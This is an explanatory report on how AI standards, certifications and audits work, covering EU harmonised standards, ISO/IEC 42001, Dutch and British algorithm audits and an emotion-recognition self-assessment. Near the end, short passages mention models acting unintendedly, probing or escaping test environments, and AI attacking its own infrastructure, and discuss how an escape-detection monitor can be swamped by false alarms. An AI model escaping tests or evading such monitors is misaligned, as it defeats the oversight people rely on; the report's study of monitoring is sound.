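A provider that follows a harmonised standard can claim a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The provider still has to comply with the law. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that the presumption shifts the burden of evidence. A provider that follows a standard can point to a method the Commission has already reviewed, whereas a provider without one has to defend its own method in detail, and an assessor has to work out whether that method is sound.

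The process starts when the Commission sends the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC a request naming the legal provisions that need standards. Technical groups write a draft with delegations from national standards bodies. An annex matches the draft's clauses to articles of the law. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission examine this annex, because a vague match would weaken the presumption of conformity and make litigation more likely. The national bodies then comment and vote. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that it reviews the finished standard and, if the review is positive, adopts a decision to publish the reference in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption arises only after publication.

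The standards are well behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The European Union gave the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, following a Commission decision in the Official Journal. EN 18286 addresses Article 17, and the other standards were still in development a week later, so a provider that follows it still lacks a harmonised standard for matters such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy.

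This gap matters most for biometrics. A company that makes emotion recognition software can assess itself only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering Articles 8 to 15, and EN 18286 alone is not enough. If no more standards or specifications become available before December 2027, the company will need an outside body to do the assessment. A company that sells CV-ranking software can assess itself with or without standards, but without them it will have to justify its methods in more detail.

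The people who write these standards have considerable influence over what the law requires in practice, and they do much of the work out of public view. The European Ombudsman inquired into how transparent the process is and who gets to take part. Its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls on the Commission to make the process more open.

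By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, and it recommended the code of practice instead. Signing the code can help a developer of these models show that it complies, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not AI Act conformity

The CV company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not by itself satisfy the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, and even a citation in the Official Journal would not solve the main problem. Dhiman points out that the standard governs an organisation's processes, while the Act attaches duties to a particular system and to the company that puts it on the market. The company could hold a valid certificate and still sell software without technical documentation in the form the Act requires, a declaration of conformity or a CE mark.

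Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company assesses the risks itself and decides what to do about them. But under the Act, software that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk because Annex III lists hiring, and a company's internal rating of "low" would not by itself change this.

EU law sometimes lets compliance with one set of rules count towards another. Under the amended AI Act, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. No such rule exists for ISO/IEC 42001, but a certified company can still save work by reusing its risk records, test reports and training materials as evidence for a conformity assessment.

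### Legal defences in the United States

Some American states have tried giving companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that make important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. A company accused of breaking it could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. A certificate would have helped the company show that it complied with a framework, but not that it had found and fixed the violation. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in 2026, so companies can no longer rely on that defence.

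A Texas law that took effect on 1 January 2026 has a narrower version. One of its defences covers a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Nobody can certify an organisation against the NIST framework, so the company would have to use its own records, such as a completed checklist with evidence attached, to prove that it complied.

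Organizations can also face pressure to follow a framework that no statute requires. Dhiman reports that US agencies increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline when they buy AI. A supplier that ignores it may lose the contract, even though it breaks no law.

### Should independent bodies certify AI?

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that the market for AI needs independent certification because buyers cannot tell careful developers from those who only claim to be careful. They compare this problem to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot recognise a good product discount every seller's claims, so a developer that spends heavily on safety earns nothing extra for it. Publishing more information does not necessarily help, because an honest account of a system's weaknesses is useful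 to competitors and to people who might sue, while a rival that publishes little avoids these risks.

Of 56 people working in venture capital who answered a survey, 73% thought that companies that handled AI more responsibly would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and the survey measured investors' beliefs rather than the performance of certified companies. Still, the answers suggest that some investors would use a trustworthy certificate if one existed.

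Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a certificate should rest on a deployed system's effects on people, including evidence that it does some good. Such a certificate would not be much like ISO/IEC 42001. For the CV-ranking software, it might mean checking whether the people it recommended later did well in the job and whether qualified applicants from some groups were losing out.

Critics often object that today's standards are too broad to certify a system against. Bisconti and Galisai support much of this reasoning, although they think standards are necessary. A general AI standard can require a company to measure how often its system misses something, but it cannot set one acceptable miss rate for every use, because a rate tolerable in content moderation could be dangerous in medical diagnosis. AI systems can also give different outputs for the same input, so a standard has to define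 how much variation is acceptable before two laboratories can be expected to reach the same result.

This objection is stronger against certifying systems than against certifying organisations. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check whether a company set a maximum miss rate, gave reasons for it and acted when the system exceeded it, without knowing what the maximum should be. The resulting certificate is meaningful, but a hospital choosing diagnostic software also needs to know what maximum the company set and whether the software stayed within it.

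Methods for auditing security are also unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, whose rankings put developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance among priorities for AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendations.

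Bisconti and Galisai propose keeping the general standards and adding a profile for each field. A general standard would define a family of tests. The medical profile would specify the minimum accuracy for a particular clinical use and the patient groups for which the system had to reach it. A rail transport profile could use the same tests with different limits. An assessor could then pass or fail a system on a stated number, if the experts in each field could agree on one.

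## What problems have these checklists caught?

Auditors who work through these checklists mostly find gaps in how organisations manage their systems, such as a missing agreement with a supplier or a test that nobody ran. Occasionally they find a system that gives wrong results.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

*Understanding algorithms* (2021), by the Netherlands Court of Audit, introduced the first set of basic requirements for the Dutch government's algorithms. The Court, which examines the government's spending and policies, consulted many government organisations and turned existing standards and guidelines into risks and questions. The questions cover governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and ethical principles such as fairness appear in all four areas. The IT management questions deal with ordinary controls, such as who can change the software. The government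 told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its mandatory framework for such controls draws on ISO/IEC 27002, an information security standard.

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied its checklist to nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. An algorithm passed only if the organisation had taken measures against the risks on every important element. Three passed and six failed, according to the full report, *Algoritmes getoetst*.

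| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing office | Decides whether some applicants are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Fine-collection agency | Matches traffic fines to the right people | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses' applications for COVID-19 support | Failed, mainly on IT management |
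| Benefits department of the tax authority | Awards housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT management |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Failed on several counts, including no checks for bias |
| Migration directorate | Checks whether foreign nationals have already registered | Failed on several counts, including no clear agreement with its supplier |
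| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several counts, including no clear agreement with its supplier |

The three that passed are technically simple, and two of them only exchange data in support of a larger process. Their passing is therefore weak evidence that an organisation could meet the same requirements with a complicated model.

The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that six of the nine organisations, including the benefits department, did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The system that holds the department's housing benefit rules also calculates other benefits, which the government, in its answers to the Tweede Kamer, put at €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households. The department could not show that only the right people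 were able to make changes. The Court reported a higher risk of unauthorised changes, but no actual tampering.

The police system forecasts crime from historical data. If officers had patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily in the past, the records would contain more crime from there, and the system might send officers back. The police did not check for this bias. The Algemene Rekenkamer could not rule out that the forecasts were biased, but it did not establish that they were. It also found that the police had collected data on nationality without using it in the calculations, which broke the rule against gathering more personal data than necessary.

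The identity office knew even less about its system. It had outsourced the passport photo algorithm without clear agreements and could not see which variables it used, so the office could not check whether the algorithm still worked as intended. If the algorithm rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often, the office might not find out. The Enterprise Agency understood its algorithm, but it had not compared applications with awards, so it could not tell whether it was approving and rejecting the right applications.

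The Court originally selected a model that the benefits department had used to choose applications for manual checks. It dropped the model before the audit started because the audit covered only algorithms in current use, and the department had stopped using this one in July 2020. The audit's results therefore leave out a model whose use of nationality the Dutch data protection authority had already found discriminatory.

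The government kept using the six algorithms that failed the audit. The state secretary for digitisation asked senior IT and privacy officers in the departments whether it was responsible to do so during repairs, and their answers satisfied her. The Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed at odds with her promise to tackle the shortcomings.

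A later state secretary wrote in a 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer that the Algemene Rekenkamer (the Netherlands Court of Audit) would examine three algorithms that year, as in previous years. The Court's 2024 report *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. At three a year, the Court would need more than 140 years to examine them all, so the organisations will have to do most of the checking themselves.

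### Swapped formulas in the probation service

The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool that predicts whether someone will reoffend, when advising prosecutors and judges. In February 2026, the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* that the algorithm contained swapped formulas and had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectors calculated that it had misjudged the risk in about a quarter of the recommendations.

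DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) gives a figure of 20% and adds detail. Since 2018, the service had been applying the formula for convicted people to suspects and vice versa. The tool also did not properly account for drug use, left out serious psychological problems and relied on old data about Swedish prisoners. In most cases the errors made the risk look lower than it was. The service stopped using the system. Its director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely.

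The inspectors used a checklist. According to a letter from the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2025), they assessed the service's algorithms against the inspectorate's own framework and then examined four risk assessment tools, including OxRec, more closely. The closer examination was probably essential, because the service could have truthfully answered "yes" if an assessor had asked whether it had documented its model. To discover the swap, someone had to compare the formulas with the groups they were meant for or recalculate some scores.

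Other questions about OxRec remain open. In answers to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the government wrote that strict conditions apply to distinguishing between people by neighbourhood score and income, and that the probation service was looking for discriminatory elements in the tool. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OxRec to explore the boundary between classical statistics and AI under EU law. If OxRec is not AI, this is strictly a case about algorithms more generally, though auditors could look for a swapped formula in the same way in both kinds of tool.

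### Recruitment tools in Britain

The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) describes voluntary audits of companies that develop or provide AI for finding and assessing job applicants. The audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and covered the same ten areas of data protection at each company. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and reviewed evidence such as design documents. They left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, such as those that detect emotions in video interviews.

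The auditors made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted 97% of the recommendations in full and 3% in part. The ICO did not publish the number of companies, so the average number of recommendations per company is unknown. Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI* (2024) reports that the largest group of recommendations concerned privacy management, followed by impact assessments and risk management.

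Many of the problems were in documents. One company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiters' policies for details, but those policies referred them back to the company's. Another company had carried out data protection impact assessments, which should identify the risks to people before processing starts. But it had left several questions unfinished and had not reviewed the assessments since 2019, although its tool had changed significantly. A checklist that asked only whether the company had done the assessments could have missed these problems.

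The auditors also found problems in what the tools did. One company kept a large database of potential candidates and promised to delete each profile after a year. The year restarted whenever new information arrived, so the company kept most of the database indefinitely. It also guessed people's gender and ethnicity from their names and other details, then let recruiters filter candidates by those guesses. An outside organisation had tested the tool for bias, but only with artificial data.

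It is less clear how much the companies fixed. The ICO (2024) stated in its news release that it had followed up and confirmed that the companies had carried out its recommended actions. According to its full report, however, the auditors followed up only with certain companies that had significant outstanding risks or areas of non-compliance, and confirmed that these had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. The full report is probably more accurate, especially since one company quoted in the news release was still working on its actions.

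### What interviews can add

The people who build or use a system may know about problems that never reach a document. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, developed a method at Carnegie Mellon University that relies heavily on interviews. The assessor first identifies who fills six roles:

- leaders
- designers
- developers
- deployers
- end-users
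- people the system affects

Each of them answers questions about the system's life, from the original reason for building it to monitoring after release. The assessor should also collect the data, code, models and documentation.

The assessor then grades each topic in a table called a maturity matrix as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Each topic gets one grade for the process the team followed and another for the outcome. For example, one topic is whether the system suits the way the organisation works. A team that never considered how staff do the task today is graded lagging on process. The outcome is graded lagging if the existing arrangement is better than the AI system in every relevant respect. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four grades, the lowest of which means the assessor did not get enough access to judge it.

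Kim and colleagues tried the method on two real systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. Managers had pushed for the tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The team had not consulted the intended users enough, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". Users responded poorly to the tool in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

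The second system was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Seven people took part, including three end-users. One end-user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge was lost when people left.

These findings are useful, but the pilots tested only part of the method. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance results or documentation, so they could not examine the systems directly. They also did not interview anyone in need of housing. The firm had already abandoned the tagging tool, so its failure was known before the assessment began. Interviews about that tool also helped shape the maturity matrix, so the matrix was partly designed around the problems it was then used to identify.

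Six experts in auditing or governance then gave their opinions of the method after a ten-minute presentation. Most thought it was comprehensive and easy for professionals to learn. One found it too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside assessment. None of the six had used the method, so their views are informed predictions. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

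### A braking system still in development

A list can also reveal problems before there is a product to audit. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list, to SMIRK, a research prototype designed to brake automatically for pedestrians. When SMIRK's radar detects an imminent collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a person. The researchers answered the list's questions as if they were a car parts supplier developing the system.

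One ALTAI question concerns how a developer would detect and respond to unintended behaviour. Two of the four planned versions of SMIRK had no network connection and no way to do either. The connected versions could learn from missed pedestrians by checking when the driver had braked. But if SMIRK braked for no reason, the supplier would need the driver to report it, perhaps with a feedback button. This gap was important because a separate hazard analysis had identified unnecessary braking as the main danger. It could cause a rear-end collision, whereas a driver could still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK had missed.

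Some of the other questions did not apply, such as those about people forming unhealthy relationships with the system. Borg and colleagues recommended versions of ALTAI for different fields and stages of development. Their study shows that the list can help with design decisions, but not whether a real supplier under pressure to deliver would act on the answers.

### The most common kinds of defect

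Most of the problems in these audits fall into five groups.

| Kind of defect | Examples |
|---|---|
| Missing responsibilities | Dutch agencies outsourced algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what; British contracts did not make clear who had to inform candidates |
| Weak access control | Six Dutch organisations did not know who had access; some British companies logged what users did but did not properly review the logs |
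| Absent tests | The police did not check their forecasts for bias; one recruitment company launched its tool without a planned accuracy test |
| Missing or poor documentation | Two Dutch organisations had no privacy impact assessment; one British company bought data without checking where it came from |
| Faults in behaviour | OxRec used the wrong formulas; a recruitment tool let recruiters filter people by guessed ethnicity |

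The tagging tool's main defect was that nobody wanted it, which does not fit any of these groups. An auditor could find clear responsibilities, good security and thorough tests in a project that should never have started.

The first four groups are the most common, partly because of what the lists cover. The Algemene Rekenkamer summarised its results under 12 elements, and only two of them, bias in the model and bias in the data, directly concern how an algorithm treats people. The others include responsibilities, privacy policies and backups. An auditor can also establish in an afternoon that a document is missing, while showing that a prediction is wrong may require the code, suitable data and someone who can recalculate the results.

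The number of findings is therefore a poor guide to their importance. OxRec's swapped formulas might take up one line in a report, next to a dozen about incomplete records, but they affected advice about whether people should be in prison. The groups are also connected, because a missing test can let a fault in behaviour go unnoticed for years.

### Why there is no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of defects an auditor finds divided by the number that exist. These audits provide only the number found. An auditor who finds 12 defects has a detection rate of 80% if the system has 15 and 10% if it has 120, but the report would look the same in both cases.

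The results also cannot show how common defects are in other systems, because the auditors did not choose the systems at random. The Netherlands Court of Audit looked for algorithms with a large impact and a high risk of irresponsible use, which probably made failures more likely. The ICO audited only companies that agreed, and those with the most to hide may have refused. A random sample would give a fair estimate of how often auditors find defects, but still not of how many they miss.

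If two assessors work separately, the overlap between their findings can be used to roughly estimate the total number of defects. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second assessor found half of the first one's defects. If that assessor also found half of all the defects, there are about 30 in total. Together the two found 25, so they missed about five. But the calculation assumes that they search independently and that every defect is equally easy to find. Two people with the same checklist tend to miss the same things, so the true total is probably higher.

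A more direct method is to plant defects. Researchers could copy a working system, swap two of its formulas, remove some approvals from its change records, and give the altered copy to assessors who don't know about the changes. If the assessors found 12 of 20 planted defects, the detection rate would be 60%. The assessors should also check an unaltered copy, to show how often they report problems that the researchers didn't plant. The trial of CEDAR-42001 on the invented company Meridian was not blind, because the researchers who planted the weaknesses also designed the assessment.

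Kim and colleagues propose a longer study to test whether their method improves systems. Researchers would assign organisations at random to use it or not, help them carry out the recommendations, and assess the systems again over several years. This would show whether the assessments were worth the effort, but not how many defects the assessors missed. A study in which researchers planted defects for assessors to find would be quicker and cheaper, but its detection rate would apply only to the kinds of defect they planted.

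## What do these checklists miss, and what has to be added?

An assessor can answer every question on a checklist correctly and still pass a faulty system. The fault may not appear in the documents, or no question may cover it. The assessor may have set a threshold too low, or conditions may have changed since the assessment. Organisations can add technical tests, monitoring or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use), though each of these also has weaknesses.

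### What an accuracy figure left out

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) uses the Fraunhofer catalogue to assess, improve and reassess a model that recognises emotions in faces. The model comes from RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer and the story on the screen changes with the viewer's expression. RIOT originally used the open-source program EmoPy. EmoPy's developers had stopped working on it, so the researchers could not fix the problems they had found in an earlier assessment. They rebuilt the model from its documentation and used the copy as their baseline.

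The baseline model sorts each face into one of four emotions (anger, fear, calm or surprise). It was right for 53.88% of the validation images, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. The documentation consisted mainly of accuracy figures and tables showing which emotions the model confused, and it contained no sign of a further problem.

The researchers found one when they examined the model's probabilities. For each face, the model assigns a probability to each of four emotions and picks the most probable one. Its confidence, the probability of the emotion it picked, averaged only about 27%. The lowest possible value with four emotions is 25%.

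They also calculated the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

Entropy ranges from 0, when the model is certain of one emotion, to ln 4 (about 1.386), when it gives each emotion 25%. The baseline's entropy was 1.38. A typical answer might have been 27% anger, 25% fear, 24% calm and 24% surprise.

The model could still be right more than half the time because accuracy depends only on which probability is highest, not on how much higher it is. Autischer and colleagues conclude that the baseline was not dependable. This seems slightly too strong, because low confidence does not make the model's choices less accurate. But it does make the probabilities almost useless. For example, RIOT's designers could not have made the film wait whenever the model's confidence was low, because it was always low.

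The low confidence may partly be a side effect of the training method, which rewarded the model for getting the relative sizes of its four outputs right, regardless of their absolute size. Converting small outputs into probabilities can give nearly equal numbers even when the model clearly favours one output.

Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, with over 300,000 parameters compared with about 1,700 in the baseline, and trained it on more varied images. Its test accuracy was 68.19%, its average confidence 78.7% and its entropy 0.53. They treat the higher confidence as an improvement, but ideally a model's confidence should match its accuracy. The baseline was underconfident by about 27 percentage points, while the new model is overconfident by about 10. Overconfidence could be the worse fault if someone uses the model's probabilities to decide when to trust it.

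A checklist item that required high confidence would therefore reward the wrong thing. It would be better to ask whether the developer had compared confidence with accuracy. Someone would have to check the calculations to answer this question, as with the Dutch probation service's tool.

### Who decided that 60% was enough?

The new model met the reliability requirements partly because its accuracy exceeded a minimum of 60%. Autischer and colleagues do not explain where this number came from. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, the assessor sets objectives that suit the application, and here the assessors had also built the model. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would have provided additional validation.

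With any minimum between 54% and 68%, the baseline would still have failed and the new model would still have passed. At 70%, both would have failed. A minimum of 60% seems reasonable for an art installation, where a mistake only sends the film in a different direction, but it would be much harder to defend for a system that alerted nurses to frightened patients.

The NIST framework also leaves its users to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which proposes a stricter approach for high-risk AI, notes that NIST does not specify an acceptable level for any field. Two companies could follow the framework equally carefully and accept very different failure rates.

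The result also depends on what the threshold applies to. Autischer and colleagues applied theirs to the average across all test images, but also reported results for different groups and conditions.

| Test images | Accuracy | At least 60%? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68.19% | Yes |
| Female faces | 69.78% | Yes |
| Male faces | 66.22% | Yes |
| Caucasian faces | Nearly 70% | Yes |
| Asian faces | 67% | Yes |
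| African-American faces | 62% | Yes |
| People aged 70 and over | 45.61% | No |
| Blurred images | 54.89% | No |

Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was more than 22 percentage points lower than for younger people, and lower than the overall accuracy of the baseline that had failed. An average can hide even worse results. If one test face in 50 belonged to this age group, the model could get all of them wrong and still have an overall accuracy of about 67.3%.

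Autischer and colleagues report this gap openly. They could not find more training images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience, and they write that developers would have to fix the problem before certifying the model for other uses. But they also conclude that demographic gaps "remain within acceptable bounds across all tested categories", without stating the bounds. They accepted a gap of 7.85 points between racial groups. It is unclear why a gap of more than 22 points between age groups should also be acceptable, unless the reason is that few older people will use the installation.

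The group figures are estimates, because the researchers used a program, FairFace, to label the faces by gender, race and age. If FairFace mislabeled some people in their sixties as being in their seventies, the results for both groups would be slightly wrong.

The pass shows that the model met its developers' own targets for reliability and fairness, two of the catalogue's six headings. The initial risk analysis had rated some of the other headings as medium risk too, but the researchers left them out for lack of time. The pass also doesn't establish that the model can identify what viewers feel, because accuracy measures agreement with the labels on the photographs, and a viewer can look calm while feeling afraid.

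The catalogue was useful for exposing missing demographic data. The researchers could not answer its questions about fairness because the original images came with no information about gender, race or age. When they added labels, they found that the faces were disproportionately Caucasian and concentrated in the middle age groups. They also noticed that the training data included no simulated head coverings, so they added these along with other changes, such as poor lighting. The new model's accuracy stayed above 66% for every type of altered image except the blurred ones.

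The fairness questions showed the researchers that a test was missing. Without those questions, they might never have labelled the faces, and the poor results for older people that the test revealed could have gone unnoticed.

### Risks that no question covers

Assessors who work from a checklist may not look for problems that aren't on it. Even a detailed method like CEDAR-42001 can only grade answers to questions that someone has already written. One way to find missing questions is to compare the checklist with a separate list of things that can go wrong, such as known attacks or past incidents.

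*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) looks for security gaps in the NIST framework, ALTAI and the ICO's AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit. Five researchers read the documents line by line and recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written might leave an organisation's systems or data exposed. They rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then used a matrix to convert the ratings into a risk level.

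| Document | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high risk | Share based on these counts | Share the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |

One table in the paper swaps the counts for the NIST framework and ALTAI, but the rest of the paper supports the counts given here. The discussion also gives a different percentage for NIST, 56.41%. The abstract of Madhavan and colleagues' July 2025 revision repeats the original percentages, including 69.23% for the share of identified risks that NIST fails to address.

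That description is misleading even apart from the arithmetic. The paper's formula divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, so the percentage measures how serious the researchers thought the gaps were. To calculate the share of threats a framework leaves unaddressed, they would have needed a list that also included the threats it addresses well. The larger number of concerns for NIST also doesn't show that its framework is less secure, because a longer or more detailed document gives readers more to object to.

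The individual concerns are more useful. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, 60 of the 136 involve processes that the documents do not define in enough detail, 33 involve ambiguous wording, 31 involve weak data protection, and 12 involve controls that the researchers thought nobody could enforce. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data moves through their systems but does not require it, so an organisation could meet the toolkit's minimum and still overlook a copy of its training data on an unprotected server.

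Other concerns are weaker. The researchers initially thought the advice to consult a data protection officer was too vague to hold organisations to. After discussions with outside experts, they accepted that an organisation could simply document the consultation.

Four outside experts each spent about an hour checking a selection of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones. The study did not estimate how many concerns the researchers had missed. It illustrates the concerns with real failures, but these do not show that following the documents causes harm. For instance, Microsoft's chatbot Tay started producing offensive messages in 2016, before any of the three documents existed.

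Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that the three documents were not designed as security standards, and direct their criticism at organisations that use them as such. A hospital that has completed ALTAI still needs a separate security assessment, and it would be unfair to blame ALTAI if the hospital skipped one.

### What 480 incidents can show

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started from real failures instead. They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm and failures involving AI, and narrowed them to 480 by keeping only incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removing irrelevant ones, such as scams and copyright disputes. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had followed nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR, the EU's data protection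 law.

In 77.1% of the incidents, no evidence was found of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale. Organisations withdrew, suspended or recalled the system in 57.5% of cases, but usually only after it had caused harm. The organisations' own monitoring detected 24 of the incidents, while outsiders, including journalists, users and researchers, detected the other 456.

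These numbers describe what appears in public reports. A news article about a harmful chatbot may not mention the company's monitoring, and is even less likely to mention a data protection impact assessment, which may explain why Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of one in only 0.4% of incidents. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also did not yet apply when the incidents happened, so 77.1% is not the share of organisations that broke the law.

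Mumtaz and colleagues found evidence of at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of the incidents that organisations detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of those that outsiders detected. They suggest that internal monitoring may improve compliance, though they warn that few incidents were detected internally and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the analysis used how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring, so an incident that an organisation detected itself was likely to count as compliant almost by definition. The database probably also omits many problems that organisations found and fixed before anyone else noticed.

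The study does not record whether anyone had assessed these systems or which checklist they used. Researchers would need this information to learn why an assessment missed a problem. The checklist needs a new question if none covered the problem, but if one did, the assessor may have needed better evidence or more time.

Despite these limits, the number of incidents that outsiders detected is a good reason to include a question about outside reports. An assessor could ask how members of the public can report a problem, who reads the reports, and how quickly a serious report reaches someone with the authority to stop the system.

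### A certified developer reports problems

Sometimes an apparent omission is outside the scope of the assessment. Anthropic (2025) got its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman, an accredited certification body. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) also includes an entry for ISO/IEC 42001.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which the company's models had done things it did not intend. The company said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact.

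These reports do not contradict the certificate, which covers the company's management system. It does not certify that the models will always behave as intended or that Schellman tested them. Anthropic's announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements of the certification. This describes how the company checks its models, but customers who read it quickly might take it as a promise about the results.

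The reports might even be a sign that parts of the management system work, since the company investigated the actions and published an account. But better controls might have prevented some of those actions. A certificate does not list the records and tests the auditors examined, so outsiders cannot tell whether a more thorough audit would have revealed the weaknesses earlier.

### When the assessment goes out of date

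An assessment can go out of date even if nobody changes the system. Suppose RIOT's owners moved the installation from an art festival to a care home where nine out of ten viewers were aged 70 or over. The model would still be 68.19% accurate on the original test images, but it would probably be about 48% accurate for the new audience. Every answer on the old checklist would still be true, but the model would no longer meet the 60% minimum in practice.

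Checklists also become outdated as threats change. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted identified a risk that AI systems could attack the infrastructure that runs them, and ranked work on understanding this risk fifth among the most cost-effective priorities for AI security. A checklist written a few years ago probably has no question about it.

Setting a date for the next review only partly solves this problem. The assessor should also write down which changes would make the result invalid, such as a new audience, a new model or access to new tools. For RIOT, a single sentence would be enough: "Repeat the tests if many viewers are likely to be over 70." The owners would then have to consider the model's weakness before signing an agreement with the care home.

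### Adding tests and monitoring

Technical tests are the most direct way to find faults that documents do not show, but a test can give a precise number from very little data. For example, if the RIOT researchers had tested the new model on 57 people aged 70 and over and it had been right about 26 of them, its accuracy would be 45.61%, with a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. They would need to test about 380 people to reduce that margin to 5 points. A checklist should therefore ask for the number of cases in each important group as well as the results.

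The test data also have to resemble real use. Autischer and colleagues accepted the poor results for blurred images because the installation's owners can control the camera and its surroundings. That is a sensible argument for RIOT, but not for a phone app that people use while walking. Even with tests, someone still has to choose the threshold for an acceptable result.

Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody tested for or that appear only after release. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company built to recognise when a model aggressively tries to probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

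A monitor like this can miss problems, and when the behaviour it looks for is rare, even a good monitor may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million actions are real escape attempts, and a monitor catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions. It would catch 95 attempts and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in ten would be real. Staff might start to ignore the alerts, or the company might make the monitor less sensitive and miss more attempts.

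Other faults are hard to monitor because nobody learns the right answer in time. RIOT gets no feedback on what its viewers felt. A court may not learn for years whether someone reoffended, and by then the tool that made the prediction could have influenced thousands of other cases. Monitoring is much easier for a delivery robot, whose operator usually learns quickly if it hits something.

A checklist should also cover what the organisation's monitor measures, what level triggers an alert and who has to act on it, not just whether the organisation monitors its system. The assessor could then ask for the last few alerts and check what happened.

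### Safety cases and UL 4600

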